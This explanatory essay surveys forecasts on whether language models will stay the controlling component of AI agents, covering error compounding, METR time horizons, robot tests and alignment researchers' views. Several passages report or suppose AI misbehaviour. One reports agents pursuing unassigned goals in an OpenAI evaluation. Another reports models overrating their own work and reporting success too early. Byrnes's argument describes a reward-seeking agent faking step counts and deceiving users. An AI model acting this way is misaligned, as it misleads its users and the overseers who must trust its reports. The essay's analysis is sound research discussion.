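Explicit forecasts about the executive core are rare among these companies. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind came close to making one in a debate with LeCun. According to The Decoder, Brown compared language-model training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale produces complexity. He pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems not in their training data, saw no sign of saturation, and expected more data and computing power to bring further gains. This forecast has no date and covers the models' ability, but not which component will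 set an agent's goals.

OpenAI's public statements are mostly about its current products. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it promised, "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" (quoted in Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). The following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams calls the fifth attempt astonishingly good.

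Anthropic is more cautious. Its Frontier Red Team, which studies what the company's models could do in risky areas, writes that today's leading models can't control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy, although newer ones have made real gains. This admission is somewhat more credible because Anthropic sells such models.

Phillip Isola of MIT makes a clearer forecast about robots than the companies do. In *Robot-Use Agents*, he writes that language-model agents may soon be able to operate any physical robot, much as they can now use any digital tool. He acknowledges that the models respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, but suspects engineers can overcome both limits.

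### The compounding-error argument

LeCun's best-known objection to this design is that small mistakes add up. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that he presented slides at a New York University seminar with the claim that "auto-regressive LLMs are doomed". An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.

Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If $e$ is the same for every token, the errors are independent and none can be repaired, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

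$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n\approx \exp(-en).$$

The table uses an error rate of one token in a thousand. The last column shows the results if the agent immediately catches and corrects 95% of its errors, which would lower the effective rate to one in 20,000.

| Length of answer | Correct with no repairs | Correct if 95% of errors are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99.5% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 95% |
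| 5,000 tokens | 0.7% | 78% |
| 100,000 tokens | Practically 0% | 0.7% |

Repairing 95% of errors makes the agent much more reliable at 5,000 tokens, but it only lets the agent write 20 times as much before reaching the same failure rate, and a long coding job can easily exceed 100,000 tokens. In posts collected on the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun similarly wrote that training can reduce the per-token error rate $e$ but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that don't generate text autoregressively.

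The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over the assumptions. LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* Fridman suggested in reply that a model might correct itself, or drift back towards the truth because of its training data.

Even if no errors are corrected, clustered errors affect fewer answers than independent ones. At one error per thousand tokens, a 5,000-token answer contains five errors on average. If the errors were independent, almost every answer would contain at least one. But if a tenth of the answers contained 50 errors each and the rest contained none, the average would be the same and 90% of the answers would be correct. A model that completely misunderstands a few requests and handles the others well would fit this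 second pattern.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters more for agents. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing LeCun's formula with one in which the system can move back and forth between being on track and off track. If an agent that is off track has a probability $r$ of recovering at each token, its chance of being on track after $n$ tokens is

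$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n.$$

With $e=0.001$ and $r=0.01$, an error lasts for 100 tokens on average before the agent repairs it. The probability of being on track falls to about 91% and stays there, whether the answer has 5,000 tokens or 100,000. Even very slow repair therefore prevents the collapse, provided that every error remains repairable.

Whether that condition holds depends on the job. A bug in a program will often make a test fail, and the agent can read the error message and try again. Miranda's example of a reliable check is Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The compounding-error argument is strongest for actions the agent can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a family's photographs.

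Prediction errors also accumulate in LeCun's own alternative, planning with a world model, so V-JEPA 2's planner observed the scene again after every action. A language-model agent can correct for errors in the same way by reading the result of each command. Neither kind of agent can recover this way from an irreversible action, though a good world model might help an agent foresee the damage.

### What time horizons show about errors

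The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task an agent can complete. It first times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Then it gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures a task's difficulty and not how long the agent works. An agent is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

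The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers by November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

LeCun's formula is consistent with this progress if the error rate $e$ falls fast enough. It predicts a 50% success rate at a length of about $0.69/e$, so a 27-fold longer horizon implies an error rate 27 times lower. But the growth in horizons undermines the conclusion that language models are doomed, because that conclusion requires the error rate to stop falling before agents become useful, and there is no sign on these tasks that it has stopped.

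Results on individual tasks are a better test of the assumptions. METR reports that an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had close to a 50% chance of success on every task in this range, as a constant error rate implies, only about 3% of the tasks would have the same result in all six runs, rather than about two thirds.

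The failures therefore depended heavily on the task. GPT-5 could reliably do the tasks in the first third despite their length, and probably lacked some skill or knowledge that the impossible third required. This rules out a single error rate for all tasks, but it doesn't show whether errors within an attempt are independent.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, points to the same conclusion. It found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. If the error rate per minute of work were constant, a system that succeeded on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only about 21% of half-hour ones. The finding is only suggestive, because difficulty did rise steadily outside this range and human minutes are a rough substitute for tokens.

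METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the longer time horizons mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes, together with improved reasoning and tool use.

The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

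Forecasters have also had trouble keeping up with the trend. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median, though METR measured it on harder tasks than the ones Cotra had in mind.

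A 50% success rate is also a low standard for the component that runs an agent. If errors accumulated at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. The true figure could be longer or shorter, and METR says that measuring it would require many more tasks.

### Knowing when the work is good enough

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy, and cautioned that progress in other areas might not have sped up as much. This matters for the executive role because an agent that decides when to stop has to judge whether its own work is good enough.

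METR's November update included tasks that depend on this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

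Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and preferred their own output to better work by people. The second fault is especially serious in an unsupervised agent, which would stop too early and report success.

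The gap may also be large inside the companies that build these models. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a general index of AI ability instead of measuring them directly, so the exact ratios deserve little confidence. Even a much smaller ratio would mean that work inside a real organisation is considerably harder for agents than tidy test tasks.

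Part of this difficulty would affect any agent. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability, set by how much the available context can reduce uncertainty about the right answer. More context removes some of the uncertainty, but the rest comes from ambiguity in the task itself. If the resident hasn't said whether to keep a half-empty carton of milk, no model can be sure of choosing correctly, although a language model, at least, can easily ask. A planner minimising a cost function would face the same ceiling, because somebody would still have to decide how the function should treat the carton.

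### ARC-AGI-3: finding a goal that nobody states

Unlike most tests of agents, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple interactive games in which the agent is not told its goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, the agent receives no instructions and has to explore each game, work out what its actions do, and infer what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs the test, lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the abilities the games require.

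*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version of ARC-AGI-3 that had six games of eight to ten levels each, with a new rule introduced at every level. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in a single private game, enough to win some levels by trying actions more or less at random. The organisers therefore ranked agents by the number of levels they completed and used the number of actions to break ties. The full benchmark's scoring also includes how efficiently an agent uses its actions.

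When the full benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, but leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. The ARC Prize Foundation verified both scores.

Astra discovered the goal of each game without being told, which is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only pursue goals that somebody has put into words. It also weakens the case for a separate world model, because to win, Astra had to learn how its actions affected each game. The designers still chose the goals by deciding what counted as winning.

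The difference of nearly 30 points between the two setups also matters because the software around a model, often called its harness, determines what the model can remember and how it receives information about the game. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, mentions other recent harnesses that did well on the public games. Some of the work of running an agent, such as recording what it has already tried, may therefore depend on the harness as well as the language model.

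A household is harder than these games in one respect, because a game moves the player to the next level after a win, but nothing in a kitchen changes when it becomes tidy enough. An agent that infers goals can also infer the wrong ones. In an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents pursued aims that nobody had assigned them (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*), so the model in charge of an agent can form its own goals.

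### Language models at the controls of a robot

Google's robots pair a language model with a trained controller. Researchers have recently tested how much of the controller's work a general-purpose model can take over.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models operated a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, each in a different scene, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The testers then gave it ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, and started every attempt from the same saved files.

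| Model | Episodes completed, out of 100 | Score with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. The models did much worse at household chores. In 90 episodes, all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. The models could generally work out the answer to a puzzle and press the right keys, but they were poor at handling loose or slippery objects.

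The result depends on how much ready-made control the models had. Artificial Analysis describes them as directly controlling the robot, but existing software probably handled balance and walking. Every model walked the robot to its destination in every navigation episode, which would be remarkable if each had worked out the leg movements itself. Anthropic found in its own tests that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller or have simple tools for orientation. The 61% success rate is therefore better evidence that a language model can direct a robot's existing skills than that it can replace them.

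Many humanoid robots have a vision-language model at the top, a vision-language-action model in the middle and a whole-body controller at the bottom. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a system from Stanford and Caltech, removed the middle layer. GPT Astra directly called a library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer, and received a report on whether each had worked. A spatial memory stored images of places the robot could no longer see.

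In one demonstration, a G1 in an unfamiliar kitchen had to gather the coffee bags and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. In another, a person asked for forgotten medicine without saying where it was, and the robot used its stored images to find it. Neither task required extra training. The demonstrations suggest that a capable language model can do some of the VLA's job if it has good skills to call on, though they don't show how often it would succeed.

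Tests on physical robots also show rapid progress. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, had a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra's average success rate was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The new model tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. On a simpler test with robot arms, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 75, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

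Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general-purpose language models first and second in its index of robot policies, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that the company has tracked since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in three months. Playground forecasts that if this pace holds, the best system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, at about $12 per task.

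Playground sells evaluations of robot models, and three months is a short period for projecting a year ahead. It also reports that the robots are still slow and that the smartest systems cost the most. A language model can reduce the delay by writing a program that runs without calling the model at every moment, which may explain how a slow model can play a melody. This works less well when something unexpected happens, such as a wet plate starting to slip.

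These results make a different kind of merger plausible. Engineers could let a general-purpose language model choose the movements, and use conventional software and a few trained skills to carry them out, instead of enlarging a VLA until it can plan. Specialised controllers would probably remain in use wherever speed or cost matters most, such as on a production line that repeats one movement all day.

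### A world model inside the agent

LeCun's case against language models presents world models as the alternative. A theorem from Google DeepMind suggests that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must already contain one, whatever its designers intended. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that receives a goal and chooses actions, and assume that it does nearly as well as possible on a large set of goals:

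$$P(\text{goal achieved}\mid \pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{goal achieved}\mid \pi')$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi'$ ranges over all possible policies and $\delta$ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. The goals are simple ones, such as steering the environment into a particular state, and sequences of them. An observer can then approximate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability that each action leads to each result. The approximation improves as the agent gets better and as the goals it can handle get longer.

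The method resembles offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an observer wants to know how often a robot's grip on a wet mug succeeds, and the true rate is 70%. The robot will try ten times and can choose one of two goals, to succeed at most six times or to succeed more than six times. "More than six" has a probability of 65%, so a competent agent chooses it. If the observer moves the dividing line to seven, "at most seven" has a probability of 62%, and the agent switches. The observer can infer from the switch between six and seven that the grip works about 70% of the time. Longer series of attempts give a more precise estimate.

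The agent's policy contains the predictive information, even if the agent has no separate module for predicting the future and its designers never trained it to make predictions. A language model that became good at a wide enough range of long household tasks would therefore have to encode accurate information about what happens to milk, mugs and fridge doors. Developers would no longer face a strict choice between a language model and a world model, but they would still need to find out whether an explicit world model is cheaper to train, easier to inspect or better at unfamiliar tasks.

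The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the complete state of its environment, whereas a household robot can't see inside a closed fridge. It also assumes that the environment is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the agent does well on every goal in the set. Today's language models clearly don't meet that last standard for physical tasks, as the empty washing machines show, so the theorem doesn't prove that they already have an accurate model of the physical world.

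The theorem also leaves open the dispute over executive control. In the mug example, the observer decides which goals to offer, and the agent must achieve one of them. A policy built on a video model or a planner with a cost function could meet the conditions as well as a language model could. The theorem constrains what a capable agent must know about the world, but any of these components could still be the one that turns a vague request into a goal.

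## Forecasts from surveys, reinforcement-learning researchers and alignment researchers

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask how capable AI will become, not which component will run an agent. The reinforcement-learning researchers Richard Sutton and David Silver expect agents to learn mainly from reward. Among alignment researchers, Steven Byrnes thinks brain-like reinforcement learners will supersede language models, while Seth Herd thinks developers will build agents around language models, with goals stated in words.

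### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 researchers. AAAI (2025) found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. The 76% may therefore be a share of fewer than 475 people.

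Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the result as a judgement on large language models. AAAI's wording, "current AI approaches", was broader and could also include video models, robot policies and planners that use learned world models. Someone who doubted all of these would be among the 76%.

As with LeCun's similar claim, even if the majority is right about scaling, language models could keep the executive role. If they need a better memory and a way to learn on the job to reach AGI, developers could add both and still have the language model interpret requests and set subgoals. A respondent might be 80% sure that scaling won't suffice, which is all that AAAI's question covers, but see only a 25% chance that the missing method would then take over the executive role. If that respondent also sees a 5% chance that another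 method takes over the role when scaling does suffice, the overall probability that language models lose it is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 21%.

In a question closer to architecture, AAAI asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques, such as formal logic, human-level reasoning would require, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. It is hard to know what half would mean in practice. A language model that writes a proof and has Lean verify every line relies heavily on symbolic methods, but it still decides what to try next.

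AAAI published these answers in March 2025, and AI time horizons have grown about 27-fold since then, so some respondents would probably answer differently now.

### Questions that forecasters could score

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. Epoch AI could score these forecasts because each had a number and a deadline. But a benchmark score doesn't depend on which component sets the agent's goals, so even accurate benchmark forecasts don't indicate whether language models will remain the executive core.

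Jonathan Frankle publicly bet Sasha Rush, a fellow machine-learning researcher, that a transformer-like model would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The bet is about architecture, and many robot policies, video models and JEPAs are also transformers, so Frankle could win even if language models were about to lose the executive role.

LeCun's Davos prediction has a deadline but no agreed test. One way to score it would be to check in January 2030 whether developers' documentation shows a language model choosing the subgoals in at least six of the ten most widely used commercial agents. Judges would still have to decide how to count a hybrid such as Nvidia's Cosmos 3.

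In the September 2026 podcast *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) discussed goal-setting with John Schulman (an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines), Beren Millidge (Zyphra) and Charlie O'Neill (Baseten). In a Chinese summary, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张 reports that Schulman expects AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work in perhaps three to four years. Schulman nevertheless thinks that defining what people want will be the last job left to humans.

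Millidge described the hardest problem as a loop in which AI repeatedly proposes a goal, pursues it and judges the result, without going off course over a long period. O'Neill suggested that transformers trained with reinforcement learning may be far from the best possible learner, and that today's AI may be unable to invent a better one. O'Neill was explaining why progress might stall before 2036, not predicting that it will. These doubts apply to planners and world-action models as much as to language models, since none has run such a loop unsupervised for long.

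### Silver and Sutton: reward from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that agents will become superhuman by learning predominantly from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data used today. They argue that high-quality human data are running out and that imitating people can't produce knowledge that no person has. They expect agents to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and Silver, his former student, led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program.

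Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. They acknowledge that earlier reinforcement-learning systems, which mastered games with exact rules, did not progress to open-ended problems with unclear rewards.

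Silver and Sutton propose taking the reward from measurable effects in the world. For a cake recipe, they would use a report from someone who has eaten the cake, whereas now a human expert might judge the recipe by reading it. They prefer the eater's report because an expert who underrates an unusual recipe would prevent the agent from discovering that it works. They call such rewards "grounded" and list many possible sources, including heart rate, exam results, profit and energy use.

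A single fixed reward wouldn't let people give an agent new tasks. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward. In simplified notation, the agent and this network solve two problems:

$$\pi_\phi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R_\phi(e_t,u_t)\Big],\qquad \max_\phi\;F(\pi_\phi)$$

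Here $e_t$ stands for the measurements from the environment, $u_t$ for what the user has said, and $R_\phi$ for the reward network. The agent looks for the policy $\pi_\phi$ that earns the most reward, while training adjusts the reward network's parameters $\phi$ to improve the user's feedback $F$.

Suppose a resident asks for less wasted milk. The reward network at first subtracts one point for every litre poured away. After the resident complains about having no milk for breakfast, the network also subtracts a point for each day without it.

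| Weekly order | Litres poured away | Days without milk | First reward | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 litres | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 litres | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 | **−0.25** |
| None | 0 | 7 | **0** | −7 |

The first reward makes the agent cancel the milk, and the second makes it order three litres. The complaint corrected the goal in this case because the mistake was obvious and harmless.

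The reward network turns "waste less milk" into a reward the agent can pursue, which is an important part of the executive core's job. Silver and Sutton don't specify what kind of network it would be, but a language model is the obvious candidate because the network has to interpret a request in ordinary words and choose relevant measurements. An agent could then learn almost everything from reward, with a language model setting the reward.

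Silver and Sutton see other uses for language in agents. A health agent's world model might predict the user's future remarks as well as their heart rate, and a language model might choose each action during planning or evaluate its consequences. But they think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and they expect agents to discover more efficient ones. They also warn that an agent trained to reason like people will inherit people's mistakes.

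Part of this forecast has already come true while language models remain the executive core of agents. Developers now train these models on tasks that a program can score, and in 2025 Silver and Sutton cited reinforcement learning at DeepSeek, a language-model developer, as an early success. If experience came to dominate that training, their main prediction would be correct even though the executive core was still a language model.

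### Sutton and Oak Lab: a model that keeps learning

In July 2026, Sutton left Keen, John Carmack's AI company, to start Oak Lab (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The following month, he and co-founder Khurram Javed explained their approach in the Sequoia Capital interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that they stop learning once people start using them, because "their weights never change".

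Sutton and Javed consider it insufficient for an agent to save notes, as many language-model agents do. They argue that the world is far too complex for any agent to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part it encounters. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot walk. Over two or three years, some learn to walk again by watching their feet.

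The difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new destroys what a network already knows. Sutton's remedy starts with a separate learning rate for every weight:

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\alpha_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

In this formula, $L$ is the error on the latest example and $\alpha_i$ sets how far the weight $w_i$ moves in response. The network would learn the rates as well as the weights. Weights that help a robot recognise any fridge could have tiny rates, so learning where one family keeps its cups would barely change them. Sutton would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually reduces the variety that a network starts with.

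This method could help language models remain the executive core of agents. Javed says that developers couldn't simply apply it to an existing model, but could use it to train a new foundation model from the beginning. Sutton isn't opposed to prior knowledge, and expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones. He also calls language "extremely important". His strongest objection is to freezing language models, so he is less hostile to them than he first appears.

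Sutton also said he knew of almost no agent that had learned a model of the world and then planned with it, although V-JEPA 2 had done so a year earlier. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, was easier to defend in August. H-JEPA came close to being a counterexample in October, but its researchers still chose the number of levels and the timescales.

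Oak Lab hopes to achieve much better continual learning in the next couple of years. Its longer-term target is a trillion-parameter model that runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed says this is impossible with current technology and expects it to take five to ten years.

### Silver and Ineffable Intelligence: starting without language

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to do without human knowledge altogether. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that gains all its knowledge from its own experience, with no pre-training. The agent would begin with no knowledge and discover mathematics, science and even language for itself, according to the notes to Silver's October interview in *A Model For Everyone* (2026), Sequoia's podcast directory. Silver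 regards reasoning in human language as a limit on intelligence rather than a foundation for it.

This goes further than the 2025 paper, which allowed language models to help with planning. Silver's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and surpassed the original AlphaGo in under two days. But Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, which an agent working in a household would not have. An agent that invented its own language would also still need a reason to do what a person asked.

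Another problem is that Silver plans to train the agent in simulations, whereas Sutton thinks any simulation engineers write is tiny compared with the real world. Sutton and Javed would let agents practise in a simulator only if the agents had learned it themselves and could therefore correct its errors. If Sutton is right, Silver's superlearner could become extremely capable in its simulated worlds but perform disappointingly outside them.

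Silver's attempt is well funded. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. Four of the six people named as additional co-founders in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

On 13 October, Silver predicted strong evidence within a year and superintelligence in three. The dates are unusually bold, though "strong evidence" could mean many things. FutureSearch's *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) reports that the company had released no paper, benchmark result or demonstration as of 14 November. Its median date for a first release is 15 November 2027, with a 10% chance of one by mid-February 2027 and a 10% chance of none before 2030. This forecast relies heavily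 on Silver's own timetable, so it is not independent evidence that the timetable is realistic. The first release could also be a minor paper that reveals little about whether the superlearner works.

### Byrnes and Herd: two forecasts from alignment research

Byrnes, who criticised LeCun's cost module, also replied to Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He agrees that powerful future AIs will be reinforcement learners, and expects them to have more in common with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that learned the rules of games for itself, than with language models. He strongly disagrees that Silver and Sutton's reward proposal would make such agents safe.

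Byrnes expects a successor to language models mainly because of how the human brain learns. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that people developed language, science and technology without examples to imitate, so the brain must have a powerful way of learning that doesn't depend on existing human knowledge. Language models, by contrast, get most of their ability from text that people wrote. Byrnes expects researchers eventually to discover a method like the brain's and build AI far more capable than today's.

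The brain is proof that such a method can exist, but not that engineers will find it soon, or before language models become capable enough to make it unnecessary. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also go beyond imitation now, although they start from it. Today's results can't refute Byrnes's forecast, because the system he expects doesn't exist yet. A public success by Ineffable Intelligence would be good evidence for the forecast.

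Byrnes objects that, under the reward proposal, a capable agent would find ways to earn reward that its designers didn't intend. For instance, if a fitness agent earns reward for a user's daily steps, faking the step count may be easier than persuading the user to walk. The user's feedback helps only while the user can detect the faking. Byrnes argues that such an agent would by default be indifferent to people's welfare and would deceive them when doing so earned it more reward. On this view, the reinforcement learner could take over the executive role in a way nobody wanted, by pursuing the reward signal instead of what the user asked for.

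Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist by training, also draws on the brain but makes a different forecast. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Herd predicted that developers would build systems around language models to supply abilities they lacked, such as long-term memory and routines for planning and checking their work. Each addition would make the others more useful, and developers would have a commercial reason to build it. Today's coding agents fit this description well.

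In Herd's design, developers state the agent's main goal in ordinary language, and the agent refers to it when making plans. People or other models can read those plans and reject bad ones before the agent acts. This is an advantage over a policy whose goals are implicit in its weights, as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Silver thinks monitoring an AI's written reasoning is already reaching its limits, and a superlearner might have no readable reasoning to monitor.

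Herd has since qualified the case for giving agents goals in words. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) warns that an agent that learns continuously may come to interpret its goals differently. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025) adds that an agent might think about its own motives and conclude they differ from its instructions. Herd's view of safety has changed, but he still expects the agents to be based on language models.

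Both forecasts depend on how agents need to learn on the job. If saved notes and occasional retraining are enough, developers have little reason to replace the language model. If an agent must keep updating its weights, developers may need the kind of algorithm that Sutton and Byrnes have in mind. According to 张, O'Neill reports that two common training methods make models lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. These results support Sutton's diagnosis, though a remedy could still produce a language model that learns continually.

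### How accurate recent forecasts have been

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd's results are a reason to doubt that language models will stop improving soon. They are much weaker evidence about whether language models will remain the executive core, because the forecasts covered capabilities and revenue, not architecture. The slight optimism of company leaders is a reason to discount Silver's three-year timetable somewhat, but most of these leaders ran companies that already had working products, and Silver's company has not yet shown one. With faster progress, language models may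 improve so quickly that nobody needs a successor, or they may help researchers find one sooner.
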